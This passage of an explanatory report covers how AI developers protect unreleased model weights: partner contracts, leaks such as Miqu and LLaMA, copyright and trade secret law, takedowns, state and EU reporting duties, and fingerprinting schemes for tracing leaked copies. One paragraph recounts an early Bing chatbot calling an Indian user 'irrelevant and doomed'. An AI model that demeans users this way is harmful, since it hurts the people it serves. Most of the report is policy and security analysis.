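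In the original version of Roose's June 2024 article, which NZ Herald printed, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In the corrected version, which JL (2024) reposted, Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run a "small flight" (a trial on a limited group of users) that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

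Microsoft's admission confirms that the test took place before the review. The claim that the board did nothing when it found out still rests on Kokotajlo's account. Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and no outsider received the weights, so this was not a leak like Miqu. The contract is private, so it is unclear whether Microsoft broke a binding term or only skipped a procedure.

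The test was small but not harmless. Fortune (2023) described a user in India named Gupta whom an early version of the chatbot called "irrelevant and doomed", months before similar conversations made headlines at Bing's public launch. It is not known whether Gupta was talking to the early GPT-4. Semafor reported that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test in India or what it had learned there.

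One weakness was probably the word "release". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in February 2023 that a company can't perfect a product in a laboratory: "You have to get it out and test it with people." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of an incautious industry. An engineer who thinks like Mehdi could sincerely believe that a small test with users is part of development and so comes before the review. The agreement should define a release as giving anyone outside the two companies use of the model, even if it's only 100 people for a day.

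Microsoft also seems to have faced no consequences for releasing the model before it had approval, since it got the approval later. A release-approval term needs a consequence that takes effect without a lawsuit, such as a right for the developer to suspend the partner's use of the model until the review is finished. OpenAI would have found even that right hard to use, because it depended on Microsoft for computing power.

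A developer that wants to be able to stop a partner's launch has to negotiate for that power, because the partner can ignore advice. *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, a Business Standard article citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft of the risks of launching a Bing chatbot on OpenAI's unreleased model, and that Microsoft launched it anyway.

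The agreement should also require a dated, written approval that both companies keep. Microsoft's spokesman was wrong about his own company's test, which suggests nobody had a record that was easy to check. He also said a "predecessor" to the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023, although Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021. There may be a simple explanation, perhaps a change of name, but partners should not have to work out later who was in charge.

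Barring a model's release until both sides have a signed approval also protects against incorrect assurances from the developer's own executives. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on testimony that OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a planned safety board review. Musk's lawyer made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo, according to Piedmont Exedra.

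### What real terms require of customers and testers

Most customers accept standard terms without negotiating. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, for example, cover AI services that are not yet generally available. Unless Google agrees otherwise in writing, a customer may use these services only for evaluation and testing. It may not use them commercially or in production, or show their outputs to a third party. The customer must also ensure that its "End Users" comply, so an employee's violation doesn't excuse the customer.

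Google tightened these terms in late 2025. The version it published that September prohibited only commercial or production use and the disclosure of outputs. By 18 November, Google had also limited use to evaluation and testing. The difference matters for people like the Discord group that reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview to build simple websites. A hobbyist playing with a model is arguably not using it commercially or in production, so they might not have broken the September terms if they kept the results to themselves. They would break the November terms because they aren't evaluating anything for the customer.

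For some early products, customers apply to test a particular product under Google's pre-release testing agreement. Google accepts or refuses each application at its sole discretion, and extra terms may apply to that product.

In June 2026, Altman told OpenAI employees that the US government would be approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" during its preview, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). This is stricter than Google's procedure because the government can refuse a customer whom OpenAI wants to serve.

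Two earlier sets of published terms, Stability AI's research licence for SDXL 0.9 and OpenAI's 2019 agreement for GPT-2, were meant to control model weights that the recipient already had. OpenAI's terms were stricter. A partner had to accept unlimited liability, tell OpenAI immediately about any leak, take responsibility for the people it shared the model with, and destroy its copies when the agreement ended.

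| Terms | What the recipient gets | Permitted use | What the recipient may not share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, preview products, 2025 onwards | Hosted access | Evaluation and testing | Outputs, without written permission |
| OpenAI, Sora testers, 2024 | Hosted access | Testing and creative work | Confidential details, and videos OpenAI had not approved |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 partners, 2019 | Weights, an interface or both | Non-commercial research | The model |
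| Stability AI, SDXL 0.9, 2023 | Weights | Non-commercial research | The model, including by hosting it |

Google's terms are stricter about outputs than the two research agreements, which makes sense for a company that wants to control what people learn about an unfinished product. But someone who receives a model's weights can do far more damage by sharing them than by sharing their outputs, so a developer that delivers weights should put most of its effort into protecting them.

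### People the developer never meets

The employee who leaked Miqu worked for Mistral's customer, so Mistral's contract was presumably with the employer. A list of permitted users in the agreement limits the risk to people both companies can name. Lokmat Times reported in 2023 that Microsoft let only a few of its teams see the code and weights of OpenAI's models, although it was putting those models into many of its products.

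Each person on the list should also sign a short promise directly to the developer. Otherwise the developer may have a claim only against the employer, which has to decide whether to pursue its own employee. The reported Mythos leak came through a contractor, so the same duties should apply to subcontractors, and the customer should need the developer's written permission before giving one access.

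None of this helps against a leaker nobody can identify, such as whoever leaked LLaMA. Outsiders who benefit from a breach but signed nothing are also hard to hold liable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a US judge dismissed a trade-secret suit by Musk's company xAI because the company had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets.

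### How much secrecy to ask for

Confidentiality terms keep testers from publishing passwords, technical details and unfinished features. Developers often extend them to opinions and test results, which can backfire. The Sora artists objected to unpaid work and to OpenAI's control over their videos. Looser rules might not have prevented their protest, but they would have removed one grievance and given the artists another way to complain.

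A large financial penalty may not deter someone who leaks a model on principle. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed the refusal could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. Criticising a former employer is much less serious than leaking a model, but his decision shows that someone acting on principle may risk a large financial loss.

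Secrecy can also hide failures of the agreement itself. A former employee revealed to the public that Microsoft had skipped the safety board. Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies argued in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be at fault. A developer can fairly reply that a tester who can publish anything may reveal a dangerous method before there is a fix. The agreement can therefore let testers publish criticism after a short notice period and report dangers to a regulator at any time, while still forbidding them to share files or credentials.

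### Copies, deletion and audits

A limit on copies reduces the number of places from which the model can leak, and deletion at the end of the agreement reduces it further over time. Miqu was already an old model when it leaked. If Mistral had required the customer to delete it once a newer version arrived, the customer's employee might have had nothing to upload. But this would not have helped if the employee had already taken a copy home.

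A customer can show that it erased a file from a particular disk, but it can't prove that no other copies exist. Having a director sign a statement that none exist is still useful, because it makes someone senior ask the engineers where the copies are.

An audit lets the developer check who opened the file and where it went. It works best when the agreement also requires the customer to record every access, since the auditor will need those records. Customers have good reasons to resist audits, especially banks and hospitals, whose systems hold other people's private data. An independent auditor who reports only on how the customer handles the model is a reasonable compromise, though a small developer may struggle to pay for one.

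### An example: weights for a 200-person company

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn, is delivering the weights of a 70-billion-weight model to Halloway, an insurance broker with 200 employees. Halloway wants to adapt the model to its own claims records, which it can't send to anyone else. The two companies agree on these terms:

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| "The model" includes every altered, compressed or merged version. | A quantized copy like Miqu keeps most of the original's abilities. |
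| Six named engineers may open the file. Other employees use the model through an internal program. | The other 194 can do their work without being able to copy the weights. |
| Each engineer signs a one-page promise to Tarn. Contractors need Tarn's written permission and sign it too. | Tarn can act against a leaker directly, if it can identify one. |
| Letting anyone outside Halloway use the model counts as a release, even in a trial, and needs Tarn's signed approval. | Halloway can't treat a small test on its clients as internal development. |
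| Halloway keeps one working copy and one encrypted backup, with none on laptops or portable drives. | At 4 bits per weight, the model would fit on a USB stick. |
| Halloway may publish criticism of the model after giving Tarn 14 days' notice, and may contact regulators at any time. | Nobody has to leak the model to complain about it. |
| Halloway logs every access to the file. An independent auditor checks the logs once a year and after any suspected leak. | Tarn can find out who copied the file without seeing Halloway's claims records. |
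| The licence lasts one year. Halloway then deletes both copies within 14 days, and a director certifies it. | Old copies don't sit on forgotten disks. |
| Halloway reports a suspected leak within 24 hours. | Tarn can ask websites to remove the file before many people have downloaded it. |
| If the model leaks from Halloway, it pays $4 million, or $1 million if it reported the leak on time. It insures itself for the full amount. | Halloway has a reason to be careful and a reason to own up. |

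The formula for leaks among researchers gives a rough estimate of how much the list of six reduces the risk of a leak. If each person who can open the file has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 200 people and 0.6% with six. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the six engineers' individual risk could be higher than average because they are the employees who best know how to copy and share a model.

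The damages give Halloway a financial reason to keep the list short. Even at the lower rate of $1 million, going from 200 people to six reduces its expected payment by about $175,000 (17.5% of $1 million). This assumes that Halloway can pay. If it had only $300,000 and no insurance, the most it could lose is $300,000, and the same precaution would save it only about $53,000. Unlimited liability in the contract would not change this, because Halloway still couldn't pay more than it has.

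Insurance can cover a sum that Halloway couldn't pay itself, but it can also weaken Halloway's incentive to protect the model, since the insurer's money is at stake instead. To preserve that incentive, an insurer would have to charge less to customers that restrict access, and insurers have little history of model leaks on which to base a price. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, so Tarn should write down how it estimated the loss.

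The agreement includes a discount for prompt reporting because a customer that will owe a lot of money after a leak has a motive to keep quiet about it. If Halloway reports a leak promptly, it pays $1 million. If it stays silent, it pays $4 million, but only if Tarn discovers the leak and traces it to Halloway. Halloway will therefore expect to pay less by staying silent if it thinks the chance of that is below 25%. Tarn could offer a larger discount, but Halloway would then have less reason to prevent leaks. Tarn would do better to improve its chances of tracing them.

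## What can the law do once a model is public?

If the fictional broker Halloway leaked Tarn's model, Tarn could sue Halloway for breaking their agreement. Tarn could not enforce that agreement against a stranger who downloaded the file, because the stranger never agreed to it. To act against strangers, a developer needs a right that binds everyone, mainly copyright or trade secret protection. Copyright may not protect weights at all, while trade secret law probably does, but only until the weights are widely available.

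### Why a licence does not travel with the file

Attaching a licence to the weights doesn't solve the problem, because terms of use can bind at most the people who deal with the company, as Henderson and Lemley point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Users often re-upload open models with different terms or none, so the next person to download a copy may never see or accept the original terms.

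In the United States, even a contract with a customer may not be enforceable. Federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") some state contract claims, especially those that would give a company copyright-like control over something it has no copyright in. Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying the transcriptions in breach of Genius's terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that its claim was preempted. Other federal courts have been much more willing to enforce contracts of this kind, so the outcome may depend on where the developer sues.

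Courts are more likely to enforce a negotiated early-access agreement than the terms on a website. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are less likely to override a contract that includes a promise to pay. In a 2024 case about copying posts from the social network X, Judge William Alsup distinguished terms that a company imposes on millions of users from a deal between two sophisticated parties. Tarn's paid agreement with Halloway is such a deal. A research licence that thousands of people accept by clicking a button looks more like the terms Alsup refused to enforce.

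As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, although users openly broke them.

### Do weights have an author?

If copyright protected model weights, even people who had signed no agreement with the developer would need permission to copy them. But US copyright requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably lack one. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

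Henderson and Lemley draw on guidance from the US Copyright Office about AI-generated pictures and text. The Office compares a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. The person giving them decides what to ask for, but someone or something else works out the result. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's influence on its model's weights is about as remote as a user's influence on the output, or more so.

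They also argue that weights are functional. US copyright does not protect procedures, processes or methods of operation, however someone writes them down, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

A developer's best reply is that courts already extend copyright to compiled software, even though no human typed its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, so the ones and zeros still express that person's choices, whereas training has no human-written original to translate.

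A developer could also compare itself to a photographer, who gets copyright for choosing the scene, the angle and the light even though a camera makes the image. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a photographer can see roughly what the picture will be, while a developer can't predict the value of any particular weight. Still, developers make many deliberate choices about how a model should behave, and a sympathetic judge might find enough creativity in those choices to support copyright.

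Developers have well-established rights in other parts of their work, but these don't help much after a leak. Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but people who download leaked weights can use different software, as they did when they ran Miqu on llama.cpp. A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. It usually took that data from other people, though, and gathering everything it could find on the web involves little of the creative selection that compilation copyright requires. The claim would also be awkward for companies that are telling courts in other cases that their models do not contain copies of their training data.

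Legal protection for weights is also uncertain outside the United States. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. The EU has a separate database right that rewards investment instead of creativity, but its Court of Justice held in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting existing material, not creating new data, and weights look more like new data.

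Henderson and Lemley do not think courts should stretch the law to help developers. They would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses of AI directly, because companies also rely on their terms of use to block competitors and discourage research. That position is reasonable for published models, but it offers less to a developer whose private model has leaked, because the developer objects to strangers having the model at all.

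### Why the Getty ruling does not answer the question

In November 2025, Justice Smith rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her finding that the model's weights are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training and have never stored a copy of the photographs.

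Smith decided that, unlike a photocopy of a novel, Stable Diffusion's weights do not contain somebody else's work. That finding leaves open whether the weights are a work in their own right, with an author who can stop other people from copying them. They could be a new work, like a newly written novel, or no work at all, like a list of random numbers.

Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*, reports that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". If Getty won, Stability AI might be liable to photographers, but the ruling would not strengthen the company's claim to own the weights.

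Another part of the judgment could eventually help developers. Smith accepted that an "article" in this area of British law can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). If a later court decided that copyright protects weights, a leaked download could count as an infringing article even though it never existed on a disc.

### Are leaked weights still a trade secret?

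Trade secret law, unlike copyright, doesn't require an author. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, have much the same requirements. The information must have commercial value because it isn't generally known or easy to get, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of an unreleased commercial model should easily meet the first requirement, so a dispute would probably be about whether the owner's precautions were reasonable.

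A developer can share a secret with customers without losing legal protection if the customers must also keep it secret. Neither law sets a maximum number of recipients. A developer with 500 customers under strict confidentiality terms may have a better claim than one with five customers and no terms. The number still matters in practice, because a judge will ask whether the precautions were reasonable for a file shared with that many customers.

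Tarn would do well on this test, because its agreement limits who at Halloway can open the file and requires that each access be recorded and the file be deleted. Meta could point to its case-by-case approval of LLaMA researchers and a licence that barred them from passing the weights on, though a defendant would ask how carefully it had checked thousands of applicants. Mistral might struggle, because a defence lawyer would quote Mensch's remark that the company had distributed the model behind Miqu "quite openly". If its customers had all agreed to confidentiality, Mistral could say so in response.

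Trade secret law, unlike contract law, can apply to people who never promised to keep the secret. In the United States and the EU, someone who acquires, uses or publishes a secret can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that it came from a person who was breaking a duty to protect it. Whoever anonymously uploaded Miqu would have trouble claiming ignorance if they were the employee or someone the employee had told.

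The legal position of people who downloaded Miqu is less clear. They had only rumours and test scores to suggest where the model came from until Mensch confirmed the leak, after which anyone who followed the news knew. Mensch had also apparently written the "Leaked from" label for the Hugging Face page. The label warned later users, but it would also have helped them in court, because it suggested that Mistral didn't mind the page staying up.

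By then, however, Mistral might have had no secret left to protect. A California case shows why. In October 1999, someone published DeCSS, a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs, and people quickly copied it to other websites. The body that licensed the encryption sued Andrew Bunner, who had reposted the program, and got an order against him. In 2004, a state appeals court held that the order was unjustified because the information had probably stopped being secret by the time the licensing body asked for the order. The court added that posting a secret online does not necessarily end its secrecy if the posting is obscure or brief.

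A developer may still have a trade secret if a partner exposes a folder for ten minutes, but almost certainly not once the model is on torrents and in dozens of altered versions. It doesn't matter that nobody has read, or could usefully read, all 70 billion numbers in the file. The secrecy was valuable because it stopped competitors from getting the file and running it, and now they can.

This leaves only a short period when trade secret law is very useful against downloaders. Unless a developer has warned people that the model is stolen, it can't easily show that they should have known, but a public warning also makes more people aware that the model is available. On the first day, a private letter to the few sites hosting the file makes more sense than a public announcement.

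Publication destroys the secret, but the leaker can still be liable for breaking a duty by publishing it. Mistral could have claimed damages from the employee, and perhaps from the customer under their contract, long after Miqu had spread. The US law also allows a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, to order the seizure of property before hearing the other side, to stop a secret from spreading. This could help a developer that found out about a copied file before its holder uploaded it, but none of the developers in the main cases is known to have had such a warning.

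### How a takedown notice works

The quickest way to remove a leaked model from an American website is usually a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains why websites cooperate: if they follow the procedure, they are not liable for copyright infringement by their users. The procedure has four steps:

1. The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the website a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy. The sender declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and, under penalty of perjury, that they act for the owner.
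2. The website promptly removes the material and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a counter-notice declaring, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The user has to give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
4. The website passes the counter-notice to the sender. Unless the sender sues the user, the website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days.

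A website that receives a takedown notice does not have to decide whether copyright protects model weights. The sender must believe in good faith that it does, and the law is unsettled enough to make that belief reasonable. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that someone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement may have to pay damages, but that warning does not apply to a developer that is sincerely wrong about an open legal question.

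Stability AI apparently never sent a formal notice over Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Meta did after the LLaMA leak. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which its agent OpSec Online sent to GitHub on 20 March, named llama-dl, a project that offered code for downloading the weights. The notice alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed, and GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the project's network.

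Meta's claim had another weakness besides the question of authorship. Code that fetches a file is not a copy of the file, so Meta would probably have had to show that llama-dl was helping other people to infringe. Meta covered this possibility in its notice by accusing the site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property.

A draft counter-notice for llama-dl, dated 31 March, argued that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable. The draft still had blanks for the sender's name and address, so it does not show that the developer sent it. One of its arguments was plainly bad because it treated publicly available text as public domain, when most text on the web belongs to somebody. Its argument that weights are functional was much better, and close to the one that Henderson and Lemley later made.

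Meta reportedly gave up on takedowns as LLaMA spread and people began to contest the notices. For each contested notice, Meta had to sue within about two weeks or let the material return. If it had sued and a court had ruled that copyright does not cover model weights, neither Meta nor other developers could have kept sending such notices in good faith for any of their models. Meta has not said that this risk influenced its decision, but it probably preferred leaving its copyright claim untested to bringing a lawsuit it could lose.

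Counter-notices are also risky for the people who send them. An anonymous leaker is unlikely to give a real name and address to the company whose model they leaked. A hobbyist who reposted the file might not want a legal fight with Meta over a free download. Many doubtful notices therefore succeed because nobody answers them.

A successful DMCA notice removes only the copies it lists, and only from the website that receives it. It doesn't affect copies people already have, websites in countries where the DMCA doesn't apply, or torrents, which have no host to notify. After GitHub had acted on all 403 repositories, anyone could still get LLaMA from another user.

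A takedown can still make a model harder to find for a few days, and a legal dispute may deter some businesses from using it. But a developer that relies only on trade secrecy can't use the DMCA takedown procedure, which covers copyright alone. It has to persuade the website to remove the model or get a court order, and the secret can keep spreading in the meantime.

### Who has to protect weights and report a leak?

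A developer may also owe duties to the public, whether or not it wants to pursue anyone. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all deal with the security of advanced models. The EU published a *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help developers comply with the AI Act. Developers can choose not to follow the Code, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the act (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

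| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; Commission enforcement of the AI Act due from 2 August 2026 |
| Unreleased weights | Large developers must publish and follow a plan that covers their security | The same | Signatories protect them, including against insiders |
| When a leak of weights is reportable in itself | If it results in death or bodily injury | The same | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
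| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 5 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the Code; fines under the AI Act |

The Californian terms come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted. The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original RAISE Act and which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed 1 January 2027 as the New York law's starting date when the site checked the law in October.

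Both state laws apply only to "frontier" models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Miqu falls far short. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 2, the base for Miqu, on about 2 trillion tokens, so for the version with 70 billion weights:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

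That is less than 1% of the threshold. Mistral's retraining added an unknown amount, but the model would have needed about 240 trillion tokens in total to reach the threshold. LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were also far below it. The EU's stricter duties start lower, since the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk".

### Would a partner's leak trigger these duties?

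California's SB 53 requires a developer to report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized removal, only if this results in death or bodily injury. If a customer's employee publishes the weights and nobody has been hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the leak alone to the state, even if the model could help people build weapons.

SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident". Under the part of that definition that covers leaked weights, a leak doesn't qualify until someone is injured. The developer could report the leak voluntarily. Otherwise, the state may first hear of it from the news and lose time it might have used to prepare.

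The first version of New York's RAISE Act, as the State Senate published it, had a broader rule. It covered the theft or inadvertent release of model weights, and unauthorized access to them, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. It also covered unauthorized use of a frontier model on the same condition, which might have included the Discord group's reported use of Claude Mythos Preview. The replacement dropped both provisions and adopted California's definition.

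A broader rule would produce more reports, including some about trivial incidents, and a developer may not want to tell a government about a leak it is still trying to contain. But both states exempt these reports from public-records requests, which addresses much of the concern about publicity. The original condition would also have excluded leaks of harmless models. Nobody can take back leaked weights, so a duty to report a leak before anyone is hurt seems much more useful than one that starts afterwards.

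The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice key takeaways*. The Code mentions the exfiltration of weights, meaning their unauthorized removal, as an example. An upload by a customer's employee would arguably count, although a developer might say that its security wasn't breached if the employee was allowed to open the file. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving the criteria for serious incidents open, which gives developers some room to make that argument.

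The reported Mythos leak fits these rules less well. The group apparently used the model without getting access to its weights, and nobody is known to have been injured, so neither state's current definition would cover it. In Europe, coverage would depend on whether misuse of a contractor's access counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect when Bloomberg reported the leak in April 2026.

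The duties to prevent leaks may matter more than the duties to report them. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must publish a plan describing how it secures unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers partners and customers. If the plan promises that customers will keep access logs and the developer never asks for those logs, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty even if no one has been hurt.

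But the law lets the developer decide what the plan promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The EU Code is more specific about people, and calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. That would cover an outside evaluator with a copy of the weights, but it is less clear whether it covers a customer's staff.

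None of these rules puts the main duty on the partner. A hosting company or customer that has not trained a frontier model is not a "frontier developer" under either state law, even if it handles another company's model carelessly. New York lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm, but the developer still has to file the report. A developer that wants a partner to report leaks to it within 24 hours has to require this in their contract.

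## Can a leaked copy be traced to the customer who had it?

A developer can usually trace a leaked copy if it gave each customer a copy with a different hidden mark and the customer who leaked it was acting alone. Tracing is harder when several customers combine their copies. If every customer received the same file, the developer can't identify the source from the file itself. Even a certain match identifies only the customer that received the copy, not the person who uploaded it.

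### Whose model, and whose copy?

A watermark is the same in every copy of a model and shows whose model it is, while a fingerprint differs in each customer's copy and shows which customer had it. Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, gave all 50 of its customers copies with the same watermark. If the model appeared online, the watermark would help prove that it was Tarn's, but all 50 customers would still be suspects.

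Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" loosely, and some "watermarks" in their papers are fingerprints in the sense used here. Mensch could have meant either when he described Miqu as watermarked.

A developer can often recognise its own model without any mark, because training gives each model characteristic patterns of internal calculation. *AttnDiff* (2026) compared these patterns in a merged model and the three models it was made from, and found similarities from 0.956 to 0.9996, where 1 is a perfect match. The method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gave scores close to 1 for fine-tuned models. These patterns can help a developer that forgot to mark its model, but they can't show which customer leaked it, because every customer's copy has the same patterns.

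### Rearranging the weights

One way to fingerprint a model is to change its weights without changing its answers. Suppose one step of the model's calculation is 2a + 3b + 5c, where a, b and c are the outputs of three neurons, the small units that make up the model. If the developer stores the neurons in the order c, a, b and moves their multipliers with them, the file changes, but the step becomes 5c + 2a + 3b, which gives the same total.

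Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, turned this into a fingerprint for LLaMA. The version with 7 billion weights has 32 layers with two blocks each, or 64 blocks. The method works as follows:

1. For each block, the developer randomly chooses 256 possible orders for its parts.
2. It gives each customer an identity made of 64 numbers from 0 to 255. Each number selects the order for one block.
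3. It rearranges the weights accordingly and delivers the copy.
4. If a copy leaks, the developer compares each block with all 256 rearrangements of its original and picks the closest. This recovers the 64 numbers.
5. It looks for a customer whose identity matches.

The method needs no training. For a model with 70 billion weights, marking a copy took 37 seconds and reading the mark took 56, on ordinary processors. Marking changes the model's answers slightly because computers round numbers, but in tests of all versions of the method, fewer than 1.8% of the predicted words or word pieces changed.

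The developer needs the leaked weights to read this fingerprint, so it can't check a model that is available only through hosted access. A more serious weakness is that a customer who knows the method can rearrange the weights again without making the model worse. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could then still recognise its model but not identify who leaked it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to solve this by basing the mark on a combination of weights that such rearranging doesn't change.

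Rearranged copies also work poorly when averaged with other models, because averaging combines neurons that have different functions. Hobbyists averaged Miqu with another model and got a usable result, so Mistral probably had not marked Miqu this way.

### Training in secret questions and answers

A developer can also teach a model to give a particular answer to a secret question. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) used ten questions, each containing a random string of characters from sources such as classical Chinese and Japanese Pokémon names. The answer to all of them was the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set also contained 50 ordinary examples, which kept the model from answering normal requests with nonsense. Training a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model took less than a minute on one A100 chip.

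To check a suspicious model, the developer asks it the secret questions and sees whether it gives the expected answers. The developer doesn't need the weights, so this also works on a chatbot running on somebody else's servers. Despite its name, the method as designed produces a watermark, because every copy learns the same question-and-answer pairs. To turn it into a fingerprint, the developer has to train different pairs into each customer's copy.

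Someone running a leaked model could easily spot strange questions and refuse to answer them. Natural questions are harder to spot, but training a model to answer them with random words makes it worse at other tasks. As a compromise, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, paired natural questions with sensible but unusual answers. For each question, they ranked the possible next words by probability, excluded the top words that together made up 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random.

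An unrelated model can't know which of the three words the developer picked, so it has at most a one in three chance of giving the right one. If a suspicious model gives the expected answer to all 20 of 20 questions, the paper's formula puts the chance of a coincidence at no more than about 2 in 100 million:

exp(−2 × 20 × (1 − 1/3)²) ≈ 0.00000002

The method could add 24,576 pairs to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model with little loss of quality, about 100 times as many as earlier methods could. A developer needs many pairs partly because each test may use one up. Once the developer reveals a secret question to prove its case, others with leaked copies can block that question.

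### How often would a match be wrong?

Quantization or further training can damage some of the hidden bits, so a developer can't require a perfect match. But if it accepts too many errors, it may accuse an innocent customer.

Suppose each copy contains n hidden bits, and the developer declares a match when at least t of them agree with a customer's code. In an unrelated model, each bit agrees with a given code by chance half the time. The probability that at least t bits agree is:

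P = [C(n, t) + C(n, t + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2^n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. With N customers there are N chances of a coincidence, so the probability of a false match with any of them is at most N × P. For 64 bits, a threshold of 52 and 1,000 customers:

1,000 × 0.000000228 ≈ 0.00023, or about 2.3 in 10,000

The same limit applies to mistakenly blaming one customer for another's leak, as long as the developer chose all the codes at random.

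The table shows what happens if the developer moves the threshold. The last column assumes that each bit in the leaked copy independently has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Bits that must agree, out of 64 | Highest chance of a false match, with 1,000 customers | Chance of recognising the real copy |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.9% | over 99.9% |
| 52 | 0.023% | 99% |
| 56 | 0.00003% | 81% |

A threshold of 52 works well here, but with a million customers, the upper bound on the chance of a false match would rise to 23%. The developer would then need a longer code or a higher threshold.

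The method for rearranging weights does better because each block has 256 possible orders, so an unrelated model has a 1 in 256 chance of matching any one of a customer's numbers. According to Fernandez and colleagues, if just 8 of the 64 numbers match, the chance of a coincidence is about one in 100 million.

### When customers compare copies

These calculations assume that the leaked file came from one customer. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, by Boneh and Shaw, covers leaks by several customers working together. Customers who collude can compare their copies, find where the marks differ, and change those marks to hide who they are.

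Suppose customer A's code is 1010 and customer B's is 1100. The two customers can see that their copies differ in the second and third places and combine them into a copy marked 1110. If that is customer C's code, the developer will accuse someone who had nothing to do with the leak.

With longer random codes, colluders are unlikely to frame a particular person, but they may still escape. Two random 64-bit codes agree in about 32 places. If the colluders choose at random between their two versions in the other 32, each will match the combined copy in about 48 places, so usually neither will reach the threshold of 52.

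However, A and B can't find the marks in the first and fourth places, where their copies are the same. Collusion-resistant codes rely on this limitation, which researchers call the marking assumption.

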